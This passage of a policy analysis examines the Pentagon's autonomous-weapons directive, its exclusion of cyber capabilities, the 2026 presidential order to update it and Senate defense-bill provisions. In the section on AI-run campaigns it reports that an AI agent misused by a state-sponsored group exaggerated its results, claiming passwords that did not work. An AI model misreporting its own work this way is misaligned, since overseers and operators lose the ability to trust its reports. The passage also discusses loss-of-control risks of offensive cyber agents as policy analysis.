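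### The wording in 2012 and 2023

The directive's earlier version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), excluded "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace systems for cyberspace operations". The 2023 text replaced "systems" with "capabilities" and dropped "for cyberspace operations". Read literally, the exclusion now depends only on what the software is, and no longer also on how the military uses it.

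The difference could matter for software that takes over an enemy's armed drone and fires its gun at enemy trucks. Under the 2012 wording, a lawyer could have argued that this was more than a cyberspace operation because it ended in gunfire. That argument was weak even then, since US joint doctrine counts operations that achieve their objectives "through" cyberspace as cyberspace operations. It is weaker still under the 2023 wording, which uses the term "cyberspace capability". The directive's glossary does not define the term, but joint doctrine uses it for a device or program designed to create an effect in or through cyberspace.

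The Pentagon probably did not intend to change the exclusion. Horowitz told reporters on the day of the reissue that the update did not alter the 2012 exclusion, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Scharre did not comment on it in his notes on the 2023 text.

Ordinary weapons are still subject to rules about hacking despite the exclusion. Testers must verify that a weapon can survive in "contested cyberspace", and the glossary lists enemy cyberattacks among the causes of failure. However, the directive sets no standard for software that Americans use to attack someone else's drone.

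### Two ways to silence a radar

As an alternative to Cyber Command's agent, the Air Force could deal with the radar by sending an aircraft with an automatic jammer that detects radars, selects one and drowns its signal in noise. The jammer is a weapon system that applies non-kinetic force, so the directive covers it, although paragraph 1.2.d.(4) exempts it from senior review.

| Requirement in the directive | Automatic jammer | AI agent in the network |
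|---|---|---|
| Senior review | Exempt | Does not apply |
| Design for appropriate human judgment | Applies | Does not apply |
| Realistic testing, including for unexpected behavior | Applies | Does not apply |
| Limits on time and area | Applies | Does not apply |
| Clear procedures for switching functions off | Applies | Does not apply |
| Legal review | Applies | Only under other rules |

The risks do not obviously justify this difference. Unlike a jammer, software may leave the radar broken after the operation ends. It may also affect computers that nobody meant to target, such as a power controller that serves both the radar and a hospital. A carefully built agent could do less harm than a jammer, for instance by freezing one program and restarting it two hours later. But the directive does not assign anyone to check which kind of agent the military has built.

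Some devices would be hard to classify as either jammers or cyberspace capabilities. For example, an aircraft might transmit malicious code into a radar through the radar's own antenna, which combines jamming equipment with a cyberattack. The directive has no rule for such combinations. An office would face fewer requirements if it called its device a cyberspace capability rather than a jammer. That incentive is an inference from the directive's text, and no office is publicly known to have acted on it.

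### Why the drafters left cyber out

Scharre gives the most direct explanation in *Army of None* (2018), his book on autonomous weapons. He writes that the 2012 drafters left out cyberweapons because they knew it would be hard to get any new policy on autonomy through the bureaucracy, not because they thought autonomous cyberweapons were uninteresting or unimportant. He thinks it very likely that if they had included cyber operations, "we would have accomplished nothing at all".

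*The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (Vignard, 2017), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, gives a similar account from people familiar with the drafting. They called the exclusion pragmatic and said cyber's special issues would have delayed a policy the Pentagon urgently needed for robotic systems. The two accounts may not be independent, since Scharre could have been among the people Vignard consulted.

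The drafters of 2012 had put cyber systems aside as a difficult subject, but by 2023 the Pentagon had a different reason for excluding them. Horowitz told DefenseScoop that "a number of different policies" already governed cyber systems, and that the department did not think adding a cyber requirement was necessary "at this time".

Outsiders can think of several further reasons, with varying support:

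- **Separate authorities.** Horowitz's remark supports this for 2023. For 2012 it is an inference, though a reasonable one. President Obama had signed a secret policy on cyber operations, Presidential Policy Directive 20, about five weeks before the Pentagon issued its directive, and officials had little reason to reopen the subject.
- **Secrecy.** *Army of None* partly blames secrecy for how little outsiders understand cyberwarfare, but does not give it as a reason for the exclusion. The Pentagon could have put sensitive rules in a classified annex.
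- **Speed.** Nextgov's *Pentagon exempts cyber weapons from collateral damage directive* (2012) reported that the exclusion gave programmers more freedom to automate and let officials launch operations faster. The article quotes no official who gave this as the motive.

The Pentagon was clearly concerned with speed at the time, even if that did not cause the exclusion. Nextgov described Plan X, a Pentagon project to build a command system for cyber operations. The project's managers asked industry how planners could mark actions for software to execute "without operator monitoring", and how a mission could continue autonomously when communications failed. That same month, the 2012 directive barred an armed drone from choosing new targets if its radio link broke.

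### Whether "target" and "area" make sense in a network

The directive's terms also fit computer networks poorly. Vignard's sources said category boundaries were not the reason for the exclusion, but anyone who wanted to remove it would have to solve this problem.

"Target" is the easiest term to adapt. "The computers on this air-defense network" would be a specific target group, and "any computer with this software flaw" would be a general class. But several organizations may share a physical machine, so the agent could disable a military program and a civilian one together.

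The term "engagement" is harder to apply, and the directive does not define it even for physical weapons. The agent might copy a password, change a setting and then shut down a controller. Only the last step looks much like a use of force. If every step counted as an engagement, ordinary antivirus software might be an autonomous weapon, because it finds and isolates malicious files without human approval. Vignard asks at what point an "automated" response to a cyber threat becomes an autonomous one. The directive's definition would put both in the same category.

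"Geographic area" fits worst, because an agent may pass through computers in four countries to reach a radar in a fifth. But paragraph 1.2.a also mentions "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". For an agent, these could be a list of networks it may enter and a time when it must stop. Stuxnet, the malware that damaged Iranian centrifuges and became public in 2010, had limits of this type. Its developers designed it to damage only one particular arrangement of industrial equipment and to stop spreading after a set date. A geographic limit would have failed, because Stuxnet spread to computers far from Iran.

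The directive's terms therefore need to be adapted to cyber operations. This is a good reason not to simply delete the exclusion, but a weaker reason to have no standard for autonomous cyber operations at all.

### The rules that do apply

The Pentagon's other cyber rules mostly control who may approve an operation and whom they must tell.

Presidential Policy Directive 20 gave other agencies a say in proposed cyber operations, and several officials complained that this slowed or stalled the operations, according to War on the Rocks. In 2018 President Trump replaced it with the classified National Security Presidential Memorandum 13, which lets the president delegate defined authority for cyber operations to the Secretary of Defense.

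Permission has traditionally been harder to get for a cyber operation than for a missile strike. A commander who wants to cut the power from an enemy plant can often order an airstrike without asking Washington. To cut the power through a network, the commander needs an order authorizing cyber operations, and the plant must already be on a cyber target list. Operators must also have prepared access to the plant's network, and other agencies must have checked for conflicts with their own work there.

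Joint Publication 3-12, the military's doctrine on cyberspace operations, explains how commanders plan, coordinate and control them. Lawyers also review cyber tools that the military intends to use as weapons, and the Air Force has had explicit rules for these reviews since 2011. Lawyers can ask what a fixed piece of malware will do, but an agent that plans its own steps is harder to review because they must judge what it is likely to do in a network it has not seen.

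Under section 395 of title 10 of the US Code, the Secretary of Defense must notify the congressional defense committees of sensitive military cyber operations within 48 hours. Section 396 sets the same deadline for notice of the use of a cyber capability as a weapon, and requires quarterly notice of the results of legal reviews. Congress should therefore learn of a cyberattack much sooner than of a waiver for an autonomous drone, which the Pentagon has 30 days to report. Neither section requires the notice to include how much of the operation the software decided by itself.

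| Rule | Main subject | Standard for autonomy or human judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Presidential Memorandum 13 | Who may approve an operation | Unknown, because the text is secret |
| Joint Publication 3-12 | Planning and command | None comparable in the public 2018 edition |
| Legal review | Whether a tool is lawful | No separate standard |
| Sections 395 and 396 | Notice to Congress | None |
| The Pentagon's AI principles | All of the department's AI | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care" |

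The Pentagon's AI principles come closest to a standard, and they apply to the agent as they do to the department's other AI. But they are general statements with no approval procedure. The senior review provides one for autonomous weapons, while no public rule requires an equivalent check for a cyber agent.

Cyber policy also has its own supervisor, the Pentagon's Assistant Secretary for Cyber Policy. In *Statement by Honorable Katherine Sutton* (2026), she told Congress that the law gives her "overall supervision" of the department's work in this area. Her office is part of the organization run by the Under Secretary for Policy, who also receives requests for senior review of autonomous weapons. Because one official already oversees both subjects, a common standard would be easier to write than it was in 2012.

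### AI-run campaigns and Cyber Command's plans

In 2012, an AI agent that could carry out most of a cyber operation was still a research goal. In 2016, the government's research agency DARPA held a contest in which machines had to find and repair flaws in their own software within seconds while attacking flaws in their opponents' software. By late 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group, which investigators labeled GTG-1002, had used an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to target 30 organizations, Just Security reports. Anthropic, which disclosed the campaign that November, estimated that the AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work and that people had stepped in at only a few decision points.

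Anthropic also reported that the model sometimes exaggerated its results, for example by reporting that it had obtained passwords that did not work. Such errors are a nuisance in spying, but they could be fatal in the radar operation, because pilots would fly into a working air defense if the agent wrongly reported that the radar was off. The realistic testing that the directive requires for a jammer is meant to find faults of this kind.

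The case is one company's account of the misuse of its own product, but other evidence points the same way. Sutton told Congress that Google had reported in February 2026 that attackers were using its Gemini model at every stage of their operations. That does not mean they left whole operations to Gemini, but the models available to attackers have become considerably more capable since then.

American plans are also ambitious. In April 2026 General Joshua Rudd, the head of Cyber Command, described a five-year roadmap to deliver AI "for all cyber mission sets". The *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026) reports that a general now leads the command's AI work and that many of its pilot projects are already affecting operations. Rudd lists uses that go beyond watching for intruders, including "exploitation" and "maneuver". Sutton wants AI to take over lower-risk tasks so that skilled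 operators can concentrate on the hardest ones. She promised "appropriate safeguards" but did not describe them.

The Army has given more detail, though mainly about defense:

- Army Cyber Command has "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team, a unit that defends military networks, made up of AI agents, according to DefenseScoop's *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026).
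- Project Griffin aims to build agents that read data from the Army's network sensors and automatically act against intruders. In DefenseScoop's *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026), an Army official worried that enemies might attack the agents themselves and leave the Army more exposed than before.
- After a wargame about a Pacific conflict with executives from 14 technology firms, the Army wanted new policy that would give AI agents more autonomy, according to a news summary carried by Newsroom America.

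The last item suggests that some existing policy restricts what agents may do by themselves. The summary does not identify the policy, so outsiders cannot compare it with the directive.

The Pentagon's next cyber strategy may add policy on AI, though not necessarily limits on its use. Sutton said in June that the strategy would contain "a very clear and specific vision" for AI in the cyber force, Breaking Defense reported. In early September, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* that officials had previewed a document emphasizing offensive operations and AI.

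### Whether existing cyber controls are enough

There are good arguments for Horowitz's 2023 position. An offensive cyber operation already needs more permission than many airstrikes, and Congress is told of its use within two days. Network specialists supervise the work. Senior review would also suit cyber tools badly, because a tool that depends on a software flaw stops working once someone fixes the flaw. If three officials took four months to approve the agent, the flaw might be fixed before they finished.

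Another argument concerns defense, because people cannot respond to an attack that unfolds in milliseconds. When he was Deputy Secretary, Bob Work told Scharre that he would let machines make some decisions where every incoming threat is hostile. His examples were missile defense, electronic warfare and cyberwarfare, including a "cyber counter attack".

Yet Work also described how this could go wrong. A machine might strike back at the source of an attack and disable a control system, causing an airplane to crash although nobody had decided to shoot it down. Assuming every threat is hostile is much less safe in cyber operations than in missile defense, where the system fires at an object in the sky, because a cyberattack may appear to come from a hospital computer that the real attacker has hijacked. Another Pentagon official, Tousley, told Scharre that he saw a role for autonomy only in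 cyber defense.

*Army of None* also describes the risk of a "flash cyberwar", in which two countries' automated systems retaliate against each other faster than anyone can intervene. Physical weapons take minutes or hours to reach their targets, which gives leaders some time to stop. Stock exchanges use automatic circuit breakers to halt trading when algorithms cause a crash, but no neutral party can pause a conflict between states. The scenario remains hypothetical, but it shows that a senior official's approval at the start may not be enough to control an agent's later decisions.

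The existing controls are fairly strong on whether an operation should happen, but their main weakness, at least in public, is that they do little to ensure an agent will carry it out as approved. A human team that discovers the radar and a hospital share a power controller can stop and call a lawyer. An agent will do so only if its designers have built in that behavior and tested it. Just Security similarly argues that offensive agents need technical, legal and policy guardrails against loss of control and unintended escalation.

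The approval rules may also be getting looser. *US military legal doctrine and the emerging wartime cyber environment* describes plans to integrate cyber operations into nearly every battlefield activity and increasingly delegate them to lower levels of command. Rudd told senators that the White House's March 2026 cyber strategy gives his command "additional operational latitude". Much of the plan for carrying out that strategy is classified, according to CSIS's *What Does the New Cyber Strategy Really Mean?*, so it may contain safeguards that the public cannot see. But if fewer senior people examine each operation, the agent's reliability matters more.

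The Pentagon could deal with much of this without sending every program to three senior officials. For any agent that acts outside the military's own systems, it could require realistic tests, a list of permitted networks, a time limit and a reliable way to stop the agent. Agents that only isolate files or block traffic on Pentagon networks could follow lighter rules. These requirements could go into a separate cyber policy or into the directive update that the president ordered in June 2026.

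Either way, they would bind only the Pentagon. In August 2026 the White House authorized cyber firms to strike foreign targets, as Tucker (2026) reports in *As warfare becomes engineering, the era of the digital mercenary dawns*. A company that used an AI agent for such a strike on its own account would be outside the directive even if the Pentagon deleted the cyber exclusion.

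## The 2026 order to rewrite the directive and the Senate bill to put it into law

The Pentagon wrote the directive and can rewrite it, so the 2023 rules last only as long as the department's leaders, or the president, want them to. Within five days of each other in June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive and the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would turn much of it into law. By early December, neither the order nor the bill appeared to have produced a new rule.

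### An update due on 3 September

Trump gave the order in a single sentence, section 3(a) of NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June on military and intelligence uses of AI. It gives the Secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to "issue an update" to the directive, and requires a review of the text every year after that. The update should take account of fast-changing AI, ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command", and follow the memorandum's general policy. The order does not specify which definitions, reviews or exclusions the Pentagon should change.

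News and web searches on 6 December 2026 found no updated directive. They did not include the Pentagon's directives site, so the department may have posted a new text there unnoticed. The most likely explanation is that the update is three months late. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth may instead have signed a version and withheld it, since the memorandum does not require publication. The order does not suspend the 2023 directive in the meantime.

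The delay is weak evidence of a dispute inside the Pentagon. The 90 days contained only 62 working days, while the department's standard timetable for reissuing a directive is 160 working days, not counting drafting. On that timetable, a reissue that began on the day of the order would have ended in late January 2027. Missing the deadline also has no legal consequence for the Pentagon, because the memorandum creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. A company that wants looser rules therefore cannot sue to obtain the update.

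### What the order could change

Parts of the memorandum's general policy point toward looser rules. The policy calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", which officials could cite as a reason to shorten the senior review or widen the exemptions.

Other parts of the memorandum could make the rules stricter. It requires rigorous testing and AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to "take corrective action as needed". The imaginary launcher-hunting drone flies for two hours without a radio link, so nobody can monitor or correct it after launch. A strict reading would therefore rule out a kind of weapon that the 2023 directive allows. The Pentagon would more likely adopt a looser reading, for instance one that counts engineers' changes between missions as corrective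 action.

Requiring a "chain of command" is weaker than requiring human control. The memorandum defines the chain as a "properly designated succession of individuals" through which people exercise authority. A commander who orders the drone's mission and a soldier who launches it both belong to that chain, even though neither picks the vehicle it hits. The phrase may also be aimed more at companies than at machines. Hegseth had accused Anthropic in February of seeking a veto over military operations, and the memorandum's terms for vendors address the same complaint.

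The yearly review could have the most lasting effect. In their CSIS paper, Bondar and Mande write that the order puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The Pentagon's ten-year limit was already a kind of cycle, but a very slow one. Annual reviews could let officials settle some questions sooner, such as what happens when a "specific target group" scatters. A drone that takes four years to develop might also have to pass its two senior reviews under different rules. However, the order only requires officials to review the text, not to change it.

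Two other tasks in the memorandum could matter more for software that the directive does not cover. The memorandum calls for a policy to govern AI in national security systems generally, also due within 90 days, and a set of standard methods for testing military and intelligence AI, due within 120 days. Officials could use either to set rules for target-recommendation software or a cyber agent without changing the directive.

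### The duty to tell Congress

The Congressional Research Service notes that Section 251 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, enacted in 2023, requires the Secretary to report any change in the directive to the congressional defense committees within 30 days and explain it. If Hegseth had signed an update on the day it was due, the committees should have received the report by 3 October.

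This notice, like a waiver notice, comes too late for the committees to block the decision, but they can respond in the next defense bill. If the Pentagon dropped the fielding review, for example, it would have to explain why in writing, and Congress could restore the review by law.

The rule is less useful against changes in practice. If officials decided that "local defense" of a base covers an automatic gun 50 kilometers away, they could argue that they owed the committees no notice because they had not edited the directive. The same argument could apply if the board that Hegseth created in January to remove barriers to AI waived some of the directive's testing rules.

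### Expectations for the update

Gallego wrote to Hegseth a week after the order and asked for answers to six questions by 26 June. He doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze how changes might endanger US troops. Two of the questions concern AI-enabled decision-support systems as well as weapons. In the first, he asks how the updated directive will prevent friendly fire caused by targeting recommendations from such a system. The 2023 directive probably does not cover those systems, so a full answer would require a broader directive or a separate rule.

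Gallego told NOTUS that taking people out of decisions about killing makes it "easier for you to go to war." His objection applies to autonomous weapons in general, which the 2023 directive already permits. The letter's narrower objection, about weaker tests and reviews, is a stronger argument. Hegseth's office had not replied when NOTUS spoke to Gallego, about a week after the letter.

Horowitz, who led the previous revision, was calmer. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to prioritize reliability in the weapons it deploys. This trust is reasonable because commanders do not want weapons that miss the enemy or hit their own troops. But officials also need to know whether a particular weapon is reliable, and the Pentagon has cut the independent office that helps them find out. Horowitz also suggested that Congress pass legislation to put human decisions about the use of force at the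 center.

In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco welcomed the order on behalf of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, and listed the update among the memorandum's main instructions. Tan argued in Just Security that the definitions need an update, not an overhaul, with a clearer limit on target groups. The Pentagon could make that change by adding a few sentences to the glossary. Bondar and Mande want the much larger change of treating targeting software as a weapon system, which would bring new programs under the directive and probably require new staff to review them.

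### The Senate committee's bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the annual defense bill on 10 June and approved it 18–9, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. The draft's provisions on autonomous weapons and military AI largely follow a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. Liang reports that the Republican majority accepted these provisions into the draft, along with substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. Kelly's version, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4682* (2026), specifically addressed human judgment in the use of force by autonomous weapons.

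The committee did not set out to stop these weapons. Liang describes the draft as largely endorsing the Pentagon's embrace of them and urging the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. Its main provisions would:

- write the directive's existing review process into law
- require "appropriate levels of human judgment", the directive's own phrase, and list features that weapons must have to support it
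- set criteria for testing, and make the Pentagon's independent testing office responsible for ensuring that the weapons work in realistic conditions
- create a repository of incidents, including failures, unintended behavior and near misses
- prohibit the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon"

The repository would fill a gap, because nobody outside the Pentagon can currently tell how often autonomous weapons fail. The yearly reports to Congress list approvals and waivers, not accidents. Near misses are especially useful to record because they can reveal a fault before it kills anyone. If a Patriot battery had repeatedly classified friendly aircraft as missiles in exercises, for instance, other crews might have learned of the problem from a shared record. The repository's value would depend on units reporting their own mistakes.

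The testing provision would give the independent office a legal duty in the same year that the Pentagon's budget request proposed cutting the office's funding by two-thirds, as Liang notes. If it had too few people, the office could formally meet the duty by relying on tests that the services had run.

The nuclear ban would turn part of the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's human-in-the-loop commitment into law. The ban covers the decision to launch, but the committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to prohibit AI in nuclear targeting. Software could therefore still help planners choose which sites to strike if the president decided to launch.

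### Human judgment as a list of features

The directive has never defined appropriate human judgment, so the committee's list may be its most important addition. By Liang's account, the systems must allow human supervision, include ways to intervene and provide several other safeguards. Applied to the launcher-hunting drone, these requirements go well beyond putting the 2023 rules into law:

| Feature in the committee's text | Closest rule in the 2023 directive | The drone without a radio link |
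|---|---|---|
| Supervision by human operators | Required only for operator-supervised weapons | Impossible after launch |
| A method to intervene or terminate | The weapon must stop, or get new input, if it cannot keep to its limits | A timer or boundary might count as a way to terminate |
| A fail-safe that enables manual control | Clear procedures for turning functions on and off | Impossible after launch |
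| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | An interface that shows the system's status | Available only before launch |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Technology and data sources that personnel can audit | Probably destroyed in the attack |

If every feature is mandatory for every weapon, the bill would rule out the drone and most weapons designed to work when the enemy jams communications. The committee probably did not intend such a broad ban, because it otherwise supports autonomous weapons and such weapons are among the main reasons for wanting autonomy. But courts and Pentagon lawyers would start from the words of the law, so the final text should state whether supervision has to continue throughout an attack or can end at launch.

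The requirement to keep records would be easier to meet for a reusable weapon such as an automatic gun. After an accident, investigators could see what the sensors detected and why the software fired the gun. The requirement would again be harder to meet for a foundation model. Engineers can store the pictures the model received and the answer it gave, but these don't record its logic.

NOTUS reports that the bill would prohibit the military from using AI to plan attacks without appropriate levels of human judgment, but that it does not detail what that judgment would look like. This fits with Liang's account, because the list describes what equipment must allow people to do. It does not set how long an officer should spend on a target or what the officer needs to check, so an operator could still be too busy to use a well-designed stop button.

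### What a law would add

Putting the directive's wording into law would make its requirements harder to remove or waive. Hegseth could remove the senior review from the directive by reissuing it, but he could not repeal a statute. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutes, so it would lose any power it may have over the rules that Congress enacted. Under NSPM-11, officials must carry out its orders "consistent with applicable law", which would include the new provisions.

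A law would also change the effect of "any lawful use" clauses in the Pentagon's contracts with AI companies. If Congress required the senior review by law, fielding an autonomous weapon without it would no longer be a lawful use. The company might still have no way to discover the violation, especially if the Pentagon ran the model on its own classified network.

If Congress put the review into law without the directive's exemptions, an automatic gun at an airbase would need approval from senior officials. If it copied the waiver unchanged, the Pentagon would have permanent legal authority to skip the review, and there would still be no limit on how long a waiver could last.

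Technical rules written into law can become outdated, which is the usual objection to them, and a detailed list of features is more likely to do so than a flexible phrase. But Congress can regularly correct its mistakes through the annual defense authorization act, and the Senate Armed Services Committee counts its 2027 bill as the 66th. It would be sensible to put the review, the officials who decide it and the reporting duties into law, and leave test methods to rules that the Pentagon can revise each year.

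### Where the bill stands

The bill stalled on the Senate floor. On 14 July, senators voted 50–46 to end debate on whether to take it up, but the motion needed 60 votes, according to LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The last action LegiScan lists is another motion to begin considering the bill, on 27 July. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, a summary of the separate spending bill, still cited the stalled bill, S. 4784, as the authorization act for fiscal year 2027.

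The House passed its own version of the defense bill on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). Its Armed Services Committee wanted the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, while the Senate committee wanted to put standards directly into law. The House approach would explicitly cover planning software, but the Pentagon would write the rules and could later change them.

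In December the House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* page listed only documents from the House stage. The searches on 6 December also found no compromise between the two chambers and no final law. The provisions could still become law, because in several recent years the armed services committees negotiated a final text even though the full Senate had never passed its own bill. But any bill that has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will expire.

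In the autumn, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged legislators to include protections for safety, ethics and legal obligations in the 2027 act. In July, Field (2026) had interpreted both chambers' bills as attempts to limit the Pentagon's power over policy in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*. That motive could help the provisions survive negotiations, since members of both parties have an interest in protecting Congress's authority, but it could also make the president less willing to sign them.

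### The three gaps

The Senate committee's text would narrow some of the directive's gaps, mainly through its limits on military AI in general:

| Gap | What the committee's text would do | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation models | Restrict certain uses, such as nuclear launch decisions, whatever kind of AI is involved | Few specific rules for testing a general assistant |
| Target-recommendation software | Require appropriate human judgment when AI helps plan attacks | No clear standard for a careful approval |
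| Cyber operations | Little or nothing, if it copies the directive's scope | The exclusion |

An earlier law already deals with part of the first gap. LawAI, a legal research institute, notes that the defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires a standard framework for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, and guidelines for buying new ones. The act also creates a steering committee of senior officials to develop policy on advanced AI. These measures cover the models themselves, which the directive does not. But assessing a model is different from approving a particular use of it, so officers could still use a well-tested model for a task it is poorly suited to.

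The 2026 strike on the school in Minab is a useful test case for rules on target-recommendation software. People reportedly approved the target, so the Pentagon could have argued that the planning included human judgment. The committee's rule would probably not have prevented the strike unless officials had interpreted "appropriate" to require a fresh check of old intelligence. If the law's record-keeping requirement had covered planning tools as well as weapons, records of how the software ranked the site would have helped investigators. The House committee's approach might do more, because the directive's detailed rules on testing and interfaces could apply to such tools.

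Cyber operations would change least, because putting the existing review into law would not by itself extend it to the cyberspace capabilities that the directive excludes. The bill would also create an Under Secretary for Cyber, Information, and Networks, who would become the Secretary's principal cyber adviser, according to Breaking Defense's *SASC's $1.14T defense policy bill creates combatant command for drones* (2026). If this moved cyber policy out of the Under Secretary for Policy's organization, the Pentagon could find it harder to write one standard for cyber agents and autonomous weapons. The bill would also have the Pentagon deploy AI agents "at scale and speed", which makes the lack of such a standard more important.

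### A command that buys and uses the weapons

The same bill would create a combatant command for robotic and autonomous systems. Hegseth announced a similar organization, the Autonomous Warfare Command, on 30 September. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it would have "service-like authorities" and a four-star commander, with a target date of 1 October 2027. The Pentagon needs legislation to establish the command in full.

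Under the 2023 directive, the new commander could not approve an autonomous weapon for development or fielding. The three senior officials at each stage would still make those decisions. The commander also could not request or grant a waiver.

The command could still change how weapons reach those officials. The directive divides most of the work between the military services, which buy, test and legally review weapons, and combatant commanders, who must use them as approved. A command with service-like authorities could do both. A committee staffer told Breaking Defense that the Senate committee's version of the command would have some authority over testing and limited authority to buy equipment. Special Operations Command already buys and uses its own equipment, and the directive expressly requires it to submit weapons for review. An update should expressly require the same of the new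 command, so that nobody can argue that the existing categories don't cover its purchases.

If the roles were combined, officers who have seen a drone confuse a bus with a missile launcher could have engineers correct it within days, without persuading another service to act. Hegseth wants the command to work in such fast cycles, with more decisions made close to frontline units. The danger is that the people who most need a weapon would also judge whether it works, and whether a change to its algorithms or targets is substantial enough to require new approvals. They would have to make that second judgment more often if they changed the weapon frequently.

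The Pentagon may not wait for Congress to define these powers. According to Vincent, a memo of 30 November set deadlines of 31 December for consulting Congress about them and 7 January for sending the president a nominee for commander. Under the memo, if legislation does not follow, the Secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Hegseth could use internal orders to give the command some control over buying and testing. He could also revise the directive to let the commander approve certain weapons, although neither the memo nor his announcement proposed this. He would have to tell the defense committees but would not need their consent unless Congress had put the review into law.
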